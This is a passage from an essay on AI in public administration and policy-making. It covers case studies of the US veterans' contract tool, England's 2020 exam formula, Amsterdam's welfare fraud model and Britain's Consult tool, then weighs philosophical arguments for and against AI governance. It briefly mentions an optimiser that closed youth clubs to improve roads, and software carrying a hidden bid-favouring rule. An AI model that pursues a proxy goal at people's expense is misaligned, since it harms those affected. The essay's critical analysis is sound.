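The developers also adjusted the tool only to flag more contracts. ProPublica found that the clarifications added to the prompts after past errors all dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, rather than ones it had flagged wrongly. Lavingia thought this was probably because a DOGE colleague had complained that an earlier version wasn't "aggressive enough". In effect, the developers were lowering the threshold for flagging a contract, although the prompt contained no numerical threshold.

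Lavingia said that staff reviewed every contract before cancelling it, and the department described several rounds of review. By June 2025 the department had cancelled nearly 600 contracts. ProPublica found at least two dozen of these on the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The tool may not have caused these cancellations, since officials might have chosen the same contracts anyway. But the review may not have been thorough. An internal email sent before Lavingia's analysis told staff to defend a contract in 255 characters or fewer.

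DOGE dismissed Lavingia after he talked to a magazine about his work, and the department declined to say whether it would keep using the tool. In a letter published by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's inspector general to investigate, and asked specifically about the role of AI and the instructions Lavingia had received. The inspector general has apparently not yet published an answer. The savings from such cancellations can be smaller than they look. FedScoop (2026) describes a federal audit of a different department, Homeland Security, which cancelled part of a contract after allocating nearly $167 million to it and then spent more than $48 million on continuing work.

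### England's exam grades in 2020

England's exam formula was far simpler than a language model, and its output took effect without anyone reviewing each case. When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled the summer exams. He told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years.

Teachers predicted a grade for every pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For most classes, Ofqual's formula did not use the predicted grades. It calculated a spread of grades from the school's results over the previous three years, adjusted this for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned the grades in order of rank. If the formula gave a class of 20 two As and six Bs, the pupil ranked third got a B, however good her work was. A brilliant pupil at a school that had never had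 an A was very unlikely to get one.

Ofqual used teachers' predictions for very small classes because the statistics were too unreliable. Those predictions tended to be generous, and private schools have more small classes. The proportion of private schools' A-levels (the exams pupils take at 18) graded A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points, more than twice the rise at state comprehensives.

When the A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Pupils protested outside the education department, and four days later the government gave everyone the teacher's grade unless the formula's was higher. The head of Ofqual resigned that month. Teachers set the grades again in 2021, with no formula, and exams returned in 2022.

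The formula had done what the government asked for, although Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm". It graded about 28% of A-levels A or A*, close to the 25% of 2019, and the share rose to about 38% once teachers' grades replaced the formula's. Williamson's target was for the country's results as a whole, so a formula could meet it almost exactly while giving a great many pupils grades that didn't reflect their own ability.

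### Amsterdam's fair fraud detector

Amsterdam tried much harder than the others to be fair. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the attempt, using versions of the model that the city gave to journalists. More than half of the city's investigations into welfare applications found no wrongdoing. Officials in the welfare department wanted a model, Smart Check, that would send fewer people to investigators and find more real errors.

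The city's officials trained the model on the outcomes of 3,400 past investigations. It scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city used a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and it consulted lawyers, outside experts and a council that represents benefit recipients. The city also had to choose a definition of fairness, because researchers have proposed dozens and some are incompatible. The officials decided that people from different groups should be equally likely to face a wrongful investigation.

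The recipients' council wanted the Smart Check project stopped. It pointed out that only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. At that rate, a classifier that is right 90% of the time would produce 27 correct flags and 97 false ones per 1,000 applications. Smart Check also looked for serious errors, so a larger share of its flags would have been correct, but the council was right that false flags can outnumber correct ones when the cases being sought are rare.

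The first version, in 2022, was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and it was also biased against men. The team gave some past cases more weight and others less until the model was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the adjusted model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

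In 2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, while caseworkers reviewed the same ones. The model flagged more people than before instead of fewer, and it was no better than the caseworkers at identifying applications that needed a closer look. The bias had returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch nationals. It isn't clear why, but the correction that made the model fair on old cases didn't keep it fair on new ones.

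Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for it, ended Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot in November 2023, after the city had spent roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consultancy. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch algorithm register lists Smart Check as "Out of use". Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who had worked on it, said the city wouldn't use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

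The city ran this experiment well in many ways. It tested the model alongside people, published what it was doing and stopped when the results were bad. But the council that represents benefit recipients had objected more than a year earlier, and the elected city council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

### Sorting public comments

Consult, a tool built by a British government team called the Incubator for AI, has done much better. When a department consults the public on a policy, officials have to read the replies, sometimes more than 100,000 of them. Consult finds common themes in the replies, officials approve the list of themes, and language models then tag each reply with the themes it mentions.

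*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first live test of Consult, in which the AI tool tagged replies about cosmetic procedures in Scotland by theme. It compares the tool's tags with reviewers' using F1, a measure that is 1 when tool and reviewer choose exactly the same themes and falls when the tool adds or misses any. If the reviewer chooses A, B and C and the tool chooses only A and B, the score is 0.8. Consult averaged 0.76, and reviewers left its tags unchanged for 60% of replies. It was bad at noticing reasons that no theme on the list covered. Reviewers tagged these "Other" 793 times, while Consult used that tag 47 times.

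Two later tests measured how far people agreed with each other:

| Consultation | Consult and reviewers (F1) | Reviewers with each other (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Water regulation | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |

The second row comes from the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), in which 125 reviewers checked 87,738 replies. They changed Consult's tags about as often for disabled respondents (27.0% of replies) as for others (27.6%).

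The benefits comparison is biased in the tool's favour, so the table doesn't prove that the tool does better than people. The reviewers saw Consult's tags and corrected them instead of starting from scratch. If two reviewers each independently changed a random fifth of the tool's answers, each would agree with the tool 80% of the time but with each other only about 64% of the time, even if every change was an improvement. The two figures in the table also come from different rounds of checking, and officials gave more feedback on the themes between those rounds.

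Results were more mixed for replies sent in through a campaign website. Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two sets of reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In a second round, with one reviewer per reply, it scored 0.86. Such a large jump suggests the score depends a good deal on how people do the checking.

Still, Consult is probably about as reliable as a trained official, and it is much cheaper. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 replies to the water review in about two hours for £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results. By 2026 the tool had supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, and there was already a waiting list to use it. The government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027.

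Accurate sorting doesn't make the replies representative. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 replies, of which 48,345 came through four campaigns run by pressure groups. If officials treat the most common theme as what the public wants, they are measuring which group can reach the most supporters. To guard against this, the commission noted where campaigns had inflated the numbers, and its experts personally read the long submissions from regulators, companies and charities.

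Drawing up the list of themes also takes judgement. In the Scottish test, officials split a theme about legally protected groups into a separate theme for each group, because they knew what decisions they would have to make. Makinson and colleagues say there is no objective truth about which theme is correct.

HUD's documents describe a more ambitious plan for public comments. The software would group comments into arguments, government lawyers would select which arguments to use, and the final rule would arrive by email "within a few minutes". In American rule-making, agencies are supposed to weigh comments by the reasons they give. If one engineer among 10,000 commenters points out that a new standard would make balconies unsafe, the agency needs to find that comment, and a tool that is good at finding common themes may miss it.

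### The critique of predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2022), the computer scientists Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argued that predictive optimisation systems are flawed as a class. These systems use machine learning to predict something about a person's future, then base a decision about that person on the prediction. The researchers examined eight of them, including ones that predict crime and school drop-out, and found that the same objections applied to all eight.

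Wang and colleagues argue that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A court may correctly predict that a defendant will miss his hearing and still not know whether to jail him or send him a bus ticket. The people a model is used on also often differ from those in its training data, as may have happened in Amsterdam. Wang and colleagues add that many life outcomes are hard to predict with any method, that the measured outcome is rarely what people care about, and that those affected have little chance to challenge the result. Developers usually justify these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, and the paper concludes that they fail by those standards.

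In *Do AI Systems Have Politics?*, Tafani (2024) goes further and argues that governments should ban these predictive systems. Tafani argues that they treat people as things whose behaviour follows from their group, when the law should treat people as equals who decide for themselves. The predictions can also be self-fulfilling, for example when police search the people a model rates as risky and therefore find more crime among them.

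The argument about equality is serious, and it would still apply to better software. Tafani's claim that the systems "simply do not work" is too sweeping. The American hospital model predicted patients' costs quite accurately, but cost was the wrong thing to predict.

The critique also applies to only some of these cases. It fits Smart Check and nearly fits the exam formula, which based pupils' grades largely on how other pupils had done. It doesn't fit the regulation and contract tools, which applied vague criteria to documents rather than predicting anyone's future. Those tools went wrong mainly because nobody had defined the criteria clearly.

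### Caseworkers make mistakes too

Human officials are also biased and inconsistent. Amsterdam found that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to those caseworkers, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, finds this hard to accept because going back to a biased process is also a decision. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human agents.

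Consult gives this reply some support. Two officials who tag the same consultation response by theme often disagree, so a tool that is about as reliable as they are and thousands of times faster is an improvement, as long as somebody checks the list of themes.

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, by Barocas, Narayanan and Moritz Hardt, rejects the comparison between automated decision making and a single fallible person. Governments rarely let one official decide as she likes. Because people are unreliable, governments make her follow written rules, give reasons and allow appeals. Software that replaces the official may also remove these protections. The chapter gives the example of a computerised assessment for people who need a carer. One question asked about foot problems, and an assessor entered "none" for one person because that person was an amputee.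 A human decision-maker who heard this would have seen that the answer was absurd, but the form had no place for the explanation.

The fairest comparison therefore sets the software and its appeals process against the caseworkers and theirs. A tool like Consult does well in that comparison because a wrong tag rarely hurts anyone and officials can change it in seconds, but an exam formula that decides who gets into medical school does badly.

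### From administration to goals

All five cases are about administration. Politicians and officials had already decided that they wanted fewer rules, fewer contracts, stable grades, better-aimed investigations or quicker consultations, and the software was supposed to help achieve this. Nobody asked it to judge those goals. The failures and Consult's success are therefore only weak evidence of how well an AI would choose goals for a country.

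The cases show how easily whoever configures the software can end up deciding what the goals are. Lavingia came close to deciding what veterans' hospitals are for when he wrote down what counted as patient care, though he probably didn't set out to. The cases also show how much administration depends on being able to check decisions. Amsterdam could find out within months that Smart Check was no better than its caseworkers, because investigators could check an application for errors. There is no comparable way to check whether a tax rate is fair.

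Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Such an algorithm could use many of the same methods as Smart Check and perhaps some of the same data. Whether to look first for people who get too much welfare or too little is a question about goals, which the city could not have answered from the 3,400 old investigations.

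## The case for automating policy choices

A better system could avoid many of the mistakes governments made when they used AI to sort rules, contracts and welfare applications. Some writers argue that once AI is good enough, governments should let it make policy choices as well. These writers disagree about what is wrong with democracy, so accepting one of their arguments can be a reason to doubt another.

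### The competence argument

The philosopher Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), compares voters to a jury. If jurors convict a man of murder without paying attention to the evidence, they wrong him, even if the court followed every procedure. Brennan thinks governments owe people the same care, because they also enforce their decisions. Under his competence principle, it is presumptively unjust to take away people's liberty or property, or to seriously harm their prospects, through decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. Brennan wanted to give more power to well-informed citizens and wasn't writing about machines. But the principle covers any way of making decisions, so it can support an argument for AI:

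1. People have a right not to suffer serious harm from incompetent government decisions.
2. On some matters, AI will make policy choices more competently than voters, ministers and parliaments do.
3. If a government knows of a more competent way to decide something, it should use it unless it has a weightier reason not to.
4. So, unless there is such a reason, AI should make the policy choices on those matters.

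People who make policy make elementary mistakes. The Gates Foundation spent about $1.7 billion on small schools in the United States, partly because small schools were common among those with the best results. The statisticians Howard Wainer and Harris Zwerling examined 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania and found that small schools were also common among those with the worst results. A few unusually good or bad pupils can change a small school's average a lot, so small schools turn up at both ends of the ranking, a pattern that software could have checked for in seconds.

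Simple formulas also do well against experts. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology. Formulas clearly beat the experts' judgement in a third to a half of the studies and rarely did clearly worse.

Brennan's principle gives citizens a right to competent decisions, but not to the best ones. A patient can't complain that her surgeon was only the second best in the country, and a citizen may have no complaint about a decent budget just because a computer could have written a better one. If so, the principle supports AI only where the present method is bad. A defender of AI can reply that standards of competence rise. Surgeons who didn't wash their hands were ordinary in 1800 but would be negligent today. If AI became cheap and reliably better at planning flood defences, ministers who ignored it might look negligent too. But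 that would only oblige them to consult it, just as a doctor may have a duty to order a scan but can still choose the treatment herself.

It is also hard to show that an AI chooses policies better than people do. Suppose an AI and a finance ministry disagree about a series of questions, and the country could always find out who was right. If the AI is right 60% of the time on average, it would take about 200 disagreements to have an 80% chance of ruling out luck. A roads department that sets traffic lights could collect that many within months, but a country that reforms its pensions every 20 years would need 4,000 years. The competence argument is therefore much more convincing for small, frequent decisions than for large, rare ones, although nobody has tested finance ministers on rare decisions in this way either.

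### Sætra's shallow defence of AI technocracy

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, argues for a system in which AI has the authority to work out policies and put them into effect. Henrik Skaug Sætra, a Norwegian political scientist, starts from these premises:

1. People should judge policies by their society's fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are.
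2. Governments should carry out the policies that are best by that standard.
3. AI is better than people at finding and enacting the best policies in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic questions.

Sætra assumes the premise about AI's abilities for the sake of argument, and says readers can consider the paper "null and void" if the premise never comes true. He offers modest evidence that it might. In one simulation, an "AI Economist" found tax policies that raised productivity and reduced inequality. In another project, people helped design an algorithm for transporting donated food, which made the service more efficient and made it seem fairer. AI has become far more capable since 2020, so the premise is easier to believe now, at least for questions where people agree on what counts as a good result.

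To set technical doubts aside, Sætra imagines a "magical decision box". A society finds a box of unknown origin that accepts goals and constraints and produces policies. In rigorous tests, its policies serve those goals much better than the policies of human experts. Nobody has found a major error in its decisions, and nobody understands how it works. Sætra considers five objections to letting something like this govern:

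| Objection | Sætra's reply |
|---|---|
| People need full political participation to be satisfied | Few people take part in politics now, and more might join in if politics were about basic values |
| People won't see a government as legitimate if they have no part in it | They would still help set society's values, and could help design the algorithms |
| Computers shouldn't make decisions that affect people's wellbeing | That would also rule out self-driving cars and even brake assistance |
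| People can't understand AI well enough to control it | Politicians don't fully understand their experts either, and can judge policies by results |
| It is unclear who is responsible for an AI's decisions | A human council or the AI's producers could be accountable |

Judging an algorithm's decisions by their results works well for traffic lights but badly for pensions, because the results take decades and until then a government that can't follow the reasoning has no other way to judge them. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* gives Sætra some support. It argues that opacity makes government by algorithm illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to the public. But people may need to see the reasons for a decision to find out whether it violated their rights.

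Sætra thinks an AI technocracy can survive the objections only if people keep control of society's basic values through a democratic process. They must also monitor the system for bias and unintended effects, be able to step in during a crisis, and keep a backup in case the system fails or the country wants to use less AI. His example of a crisis is the Covid-19 pandemic, which caused problems for many models trained on normal behaviour.

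Sætra also worries that putting an AI in power means, in a sense, putting its makers in power, and most of them want to make a profit. He would use the magical decision box if God had created it, but he thinks one from a technology company needs much more supervision.

The premises cover only "certain areas", so somebody would have to decide which questions to give to the AI. That is a political choice too, and a government could use it to take an unpopular issue away from voters.

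Sætra's more recent work is less supportive of the idea. In *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, an episode of the podcast Pondering AI, he said that a society's goals are not "some objective, predetermined output" for a system to aim at, because people keep remaking them through politics. In *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*, he warns that if democracy is valuable only for its results, better AI will make it harder to defend. The shallow defence is perhaps most useful as a challenge to people who have never asked themselves what they value in democracy besides its results.

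### The bandwidth argument

If a voter is equally likely to choose any of five parties, her ballot carries log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. If she votes in 15 national elections during her life, she sends about 35 bits, roughly as much as seven random letters. Politicians have to work out from this what she thinks about schools, pensions, immigration and hundreds of other things.

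The security expert Bruce Schneier and the AI researcher Tantum Collins call this a "lossy bottleneck", because most of what people want gets lost on the way. Schneier, in *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*, compares a ballot to a restaurant menu, which exists because the chef has no time to discuss dinner with every customer. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders took the idea further in their book *Rewiring Democracy*, which AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) excerpts. The argument can be put like this:

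1. Governments should do what citizens want, as closely as they can.
2. Elections give governments very little information about what citizens want.
3. AI delegates that learn each person's views could give governments far more.
4. So governments should let AI delegates take part in policy choices.

At first, a delegate might only advise its owner how to vote, which would make it practical to hold ballots with hundreds of questions. More speculatively, it could vote for her. In the most radical version, millions of delegates would debate and vote on laws, and consult their owners on the issues those owners care about most. Schneier and Sanders point out that a popular proposal can fail today because its wording is slightly off, and its supporters may then wait years for another ballot. Delegates could amend the wording and vote again. They could also represent people who vote less often,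 such as those on lower incomes, if everyone had equal access to a delegate.

Using AI delegates is nearly the opposite of rule by experts. Brennan complains that governments listen to badly informed voters, while Schneier and Sanders think governments learn too little about what voters want. Suppose most residents want free parking in the city centre, and a good model predicts that it would cause traffic jams they would hate. An AI technocracy would refuse free parking, but AI delegates might vote for it. Anyone who accepts both arguments has to say which system should decide when the two disagree.

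A delegate can't create information about its owner, however many votes it casts. If Dana answers 50 yes-or-no questions and her delegate then votes on 1,000 bills, the data-processing inequality implies that those votes contain at most 50 bits of information about her. To fill the gaps, the delegate relies on what its model has learned about other people. Many of its guesses may be right, but the votes would partly reflect the choices of the company that trained the model.

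Still, 50 bits is a lot more than 2.3, and the delegate can ask more questions. Schneier and Sanders suggest that it guess its owner's answer to a new question, check the guess with her, and use its mistakes to learn how often it needs to consult her. That would work well for people who reply, but few users of Low and colleagues' website ever corrected their delegates.

Knowing people's wishes in detail also doesn't remove the conflicts between those wishes, because a policy, unlike a restaurant meal, has to be the same for everyone. Schneier and Sanders hope that better representation would make policies more stable, but it could make them less so. If delegates can propose any amendment at any time, there may always be one that a majority prefers to the current policy, as when three districts divide a budget.

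### The impartiality argument

When Edi Rama said that Diella "has no cousins", he was giving a short version of this argument:

1. Governments should treat similar cases alike, whoever is involved.
2. Politicians and officials often favour friends, donors and relatives.
3. Software can apply one standard to every case, takes no bribes, and is easier to test for favouritism than a person is.
4. So software should make the decisions where favouritism is a serious risk.

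Sætra makes a similar point. If a machine can't be moral, he writes, it can't be immoral either, and power can't corrupt it.

An automated system can be tested for bias in ways that a minister can't. Auditors can give a procurement system 1,000 pairs of bids that are identical except for the bidder's name. If the system treats the two bids differently in even 1% of pairs, the auditors will almost certainly find out. The same test wouldn't work on a minister, who would notice that the bids were duplicates.

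But people who used to bribe officials can try to influence the software instead. A road builder might lobby the city to change the software's objective. Raising the weight for roads from 3 to 4 in the formula for the €14 million budget would move almost €1.7 million a year from buses and libraries to roads, and the software would apply the new formula consistently. The software's owner could also add a hidden rule that favours any bid containing a certain phrase. The auditors' 1,000 pairs wouldn't reveal the rule unless one of them contained that phrase.

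Training data can also be influenced. Four campaigns produced nearly all the replies to the British water review, so a model that learned public opinion from those replies would mostly have learned the campaigns' views. Corrupting a national system is also worth more to a firm than bribing a town clerk, because the firm could win contracts across the country instead of in one town.

A defender of automation can reply that this kind of corruption is easier to detect, because a changed weight in a published formula leaves more evidence than a private promise. This is a good reply if the government publishes the objective, records every change and lets outsiders test the exact version it uses. Outsiders rarely get that much access, so the impartiality argument depends on governments being more open about their software than they usually are.

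Software can also reduce corruption without making any decisions. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched a project whose program, Rosie, looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes them. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) gives it as an example of how AI could help citizens keep politicians in check, provided that AI companies have little central influence over what their models tell people. If ministers take bribes, monitoring them may work as well as replacing them with software.

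### The comparison argument

Defenders of automation often answer an objection by pointing out that politicians have the same fault. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. When a country chooses how to govern itself, it should compare the options it really has, and not hold one of them to an ideal standard.
2. Elected governments already chase poll ratings, growth figures and donors' approval, and few people understand how they reach their decisions.
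3. On some matters, AI would be no worse in these respects and better in others.
4. So the faults they share are no reason to reject AI on those matters.

Sætra writes that an AI technocracy doesn't have to be ideal, only better than the present system, and that he would welcome one that made government more efficient and left the rest of political life unchanged. Schneier and Sanders add that people already leave most decisions to institutions whose workings they can't follow. For example, parents care about their children's education, but most don't have time to read the texts their schools assign.

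The argument does defeat some common objections. Finance ministries often pursue proxies and reason in ways that are hard to follow, so it isn't enough to object that an AI would do the same.

The philosopher John Danaher, whom Sætra cites, replies that an existing problem is no reason to accept a worse version of it. The same proxy can do more harm when it is pursued more effectively. A minister who chases growth figures does so imperfectly and for a few years, while also worrying about hospitals, newspapers and her own party. An optimiser with no other goals could go much further, like the one that closed the youth clubs to improve the roads. Sætra's condition that everything else stays the same may be the hardest to meet.

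Besides keeping the present system or letting an AI decide, a city could have its councillors take the AI's advice. Suppose that, on a measure everyone accepts, the council's budgets score 50 now, the AI's budgets score 70, and the budgets of councillors who take its advice score 67. Letting the AI decide gains 20 points over the present system but only 3 over taking its advice, and the city would have to ask whether those 3 points are worth giving up the power to reject the AI's decisions.

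The real figures might be worse for the councillors. In the hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues, doctors could overrule the software, but this made little difference to which patients got help. If councillors advised by the AI scored only 55, the case for letting it decide would be much stronger. A city could measure this on small decisions, such as the timing of roadworks, before risking larger ones.

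### Public support for replacing politicians

IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reports on a 2019 survey in eight countries. A quarter of respondents preferred AI to make important decisions about running their country. In the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom, the share was about a third.

Two years later, IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* put support at 51% in Europe. The question had changed, so the figures don't show that support had doubled. According to Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021), the researchers asked about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI. Someone who just wanted fewer politicians might have said yes. Majorities in the United Kingdom (69%), the Netherlands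 (56%) and Germany (54%) still opposed the idea.

IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024) asked something closer to what Schneier and Sanders propose, which was whether people would trust an AI app that knew their political opinions to vote for them. Only 21.2% said yes. Support was 34.8% among people aged 18 to 24, 8.8% among those over 65, and 7.0% in the United Kingdom. The same survey asked which decisions people were comfortable with AI making:

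| Decision | Yes, fully automatic | Yes, with human supervision | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
| Setting welfare benefits | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
| Granting immigration visas | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Granting parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% |

Support for AI decisions falls as they become more serious for the person affected, and most supporters want a human to supervise. Most of these decisions also involve applying rules to cases, so support for AI that processes tax returns doesn't show that people want it to set the tax rate.

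In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), the latest survey in the series, 90% of respondents preferred an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI. This is hard to reconcile with a widespread wish for AI rule, although people may be more willing to replace a distant parliament than a boss they see every day.

The people who ran the surveys mostly interpreted support for AI politicians as dissatisfaction with politics. Diego Rubio, who directed the research centre in 2019, thought it probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians. Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021) quotes his colleague Oscar Jonsson on a "decades long decline of belief in democracy". In 2019, 70% of respondents also wanted politicians to take strong measures to curb automation, even if that slowed technological progress. People who say they would prefer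 an algorithm to their member of parliament may prefer almost any alternative.

The answers also don't suggest that people want less say. In 2024, 86.5% of respondents thought governments should get citizens' approval before using AI, even for public services such as traffic and tax returns.

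## The case against, even if the algorithm predicts well

Many objections to automating policy choices are about mistakes, such as proxies that mislead or AI delegates that misjudge their owners. To see which objections remain without the mistakes, imagine a country that settles a dozen questions a year by referendum. Before each campaign begins, officials seal a system's forecast of the result in an envelope. For 20 years every forecast is exactly right. Referendums are expensive and bad-tempered, so the country stops holding them. Instead, the government runs the system on each question and enacts the result it forecasts.

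After Nate Silver successfully forecast the 2012 American election, a researcher asked in a blog post, *do we want to be able to predict an election result*, "What is the point of voting, if we have 99.999% accurate predictions?" With 50 million voters, that accuracy would mean 500 wrongly predicted votes, which could change the result only if the two sides were within about 1,000 votes. Anyone who thinks the will of the people is just the sum of their preferences should find it hard to say what a country would lose by replacing the vote with such a prediction.

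The decision can depend on which vote the system forecasts. In the town where 60% of residents oppose a new homeless shelter, suppose that residents would meet some of the people who need it during a campaign, and that 52% would then vote in favour. A *snapshot forecaster*, which predicts how people would vote today, would cancel the shelter. A *campaign forecaster*, like the one with the envelopes, would build it. But most residents would still oppose it, because the campaign that would have changed minds never took place.

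### Lechterman's challenge

In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman imagines an AI "algocrat" that reads everything ever digitised, forms its own judgements about justice and the common good, and overrules people's preferences when it finds them unreasonable. He asks which theories of democracy could still defend voting if this AI governed better than people do.

Many philosophers value democracy for its results, such as peace, prosperity and respect for rights. They can object that today's AI is biased and easy to hack, but those flaws only justify waiting for better AI. Lechterman argues that once the flaws are fixed, these philosophers would be morally obliged to hand over power if they are consistent. One reply is that people disagree about what counts as a good result, so it may be impossible to show that the AI governs better. This is a weaker reply for results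 nearly everyone wants, such as fewer famines.

Other philosophers value democracy because it treats people as equals. If a king or a rich elite rules, some people rank above others. Lechterman doubts that this theory can defend voting either, because the algocrat is not a fellow citizen, enjoys no privileges and would rule over everyone equally. This seems right about the algocrat as he imagines it, but a real system would have owners and engineers, who would rank above everyone else if they could change what it does.

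Lechterman thinks the best remaining defence is that people who have no part in making their laws will feel alienated from the society those laws create, even if the laws serve them well. He admits that it is unclear how much this matters, and that many people might accept some alienation in exchange for much less injustice.

It is easier to argue against the perfect forecaster than against the algocrat. The forecaster produces the same laws that voters would have chosen, so replacing the vote with it would save time and money but not reduce injustice. Even a modest reason to value voting might outweigh those savings, but it would take a very strong one to justify rejecting an AI that could end poverty.

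### Why a forecast is not permission

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines an AI called Landru that studies the whole population's wishes and proposes policies that people generally agree are far better than the politicians' own. Politicians start copying its proposals until they seem like expensive middlemen, and the public votes to let Landru decide everything. Slater thinks it matters that people authorise the decisions that shape their lives, as well as that government responds to public opinion and governs well. If only the last two mattered, a country that could build Landru ought to use it.

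Slater gives the example of an assistant who orders new furniture without asking his employer. She would have asked for it later anyway, but Slater thinks she could still reasonably feel wronged. Similarly, a surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask her. Doctors rely on a guess about what a patient would want only when she can't answer, and voters can answer.

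This objection applies in full even to a perfect forecaster. But an electorate is different from a patient, because a resident who votes against a law and loses hasn't agreed to it, whether officials counted ballots or read a forecast. A single vote among 50 million also almost never changes the result. The authorisation therefore has to come from the people as a group. Slater acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether a group can be an agent, and he assumes that what is true of a person's autonomy is also true of a nation's.

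The country could also authorise the forecaster itself. If the employer had told her assistant to order whatever he thought she would want, he wouldn't have wronged her. Slater says she might still feel something was missing, because she hadn't made the decision. He thinks the public needs enough information to be responsible for the results and more than an occasional say, but he doesn't specify how often people should vote. His argument counts strongly against a forecaster that takes over without a mandate. It is less clear that the argument rules out one whose mandate voters renew every four years after hearing what it has done, since most countries authorise their governments in roughly that way.

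### A ruler nobody can remove

The philosopher Philip Pettit describes a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with her. She is still unfree, because he could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit calls this domination, which occurs when an agent has the power to interfere intentionally with a person's choices and nothing adequately controls that power. Citizens under the perfect forecaster seem to be in a similar position. They get every law they would have voted for, but they can't vote out the system or the people who run it if either starts doing something else.

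Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, use Pettit's theory to argue that software can't dominate anyone because it has no will, so a government that replaces officials with software makes people freer. For example, nobody has to be polite to a speed camera, but people may feel they have to be polite to a police officer, who has power over them because he may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion".

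Their argument is about applying laws, not making them. They accept that software can carry out its designer's will, and to prevent this they want the people's representatives to introduce the system, citizens to be able to contest its decisions, and the system to consider only factors that everyone can accept. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, also attributes the danger to developers, who can hold uncontrolled power over the people subject to their systems.

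Suppose a majority of citizens came to want voting back. If someone asked the perfect forecaster whether most citizens wanted this, it would answer yes, and the country would hold elections again. So in a sense the majority can remove the forecaster, but only if the government is willing to ask the question and obey the answer. The majority depends on the government in the way that a slave whose master promises to free her as soon as she wants to leave still depends on him to keep his promise.

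Making the forecaster more accurate doesn't solve this problem, but giving citizens a separate way to remove it could. If they gave up referendums but still elected the government that ran the forecaster, they would keep control, because they could vote for a party that promised to switch it off. Democratic minimalists, whose position *A democratic minimalist's response* (2026) defends, would insist on keeping those elections in any case, because they value regular elections and the rotation of power in their own right, even when the results are illiberal.

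### The threat of algocracy

John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses the word "algocracy" for something more ordinary than Lechterman's all-knowing ruler. He means a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what people can do and understand. People often worry that such systems collect their data secretly. Danaher is more concerned that nobody can follow the reasoning:

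1. Legitimate ways of making public decisions must let people take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for people to do either.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher fears that governments, by adopting one useful system after another, could end up like the workers in an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space, so that a novel may sit next to a frying pan. The workers know the purpose is to save space, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher doesn't think it is enough for citizens to know a system's general purpose. A taxpayer who knows only that software looks for likely tax evaders can't dispute the factors that led it to pick her.

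Danaher doesn't want to get rid of these systems, because they may catch more tax evaders and be less biased than officials. He considers four ways to keep people involved, and doubts that any of them would be enough alone:

| Proposal | Danaher's main doubt |
|---|---|
| Humans review the algorithms | Few people could do it, so power would pass to experts |
| Drugs or implants improve people's thinking | The systems would probably still be too complex to understand |
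| Citizens record what officials do | A recording doesn't show how an algorithm reached its result |
| Everyone has a personal AI assistant | People would depend on whoever built it, and might simply defer to it |

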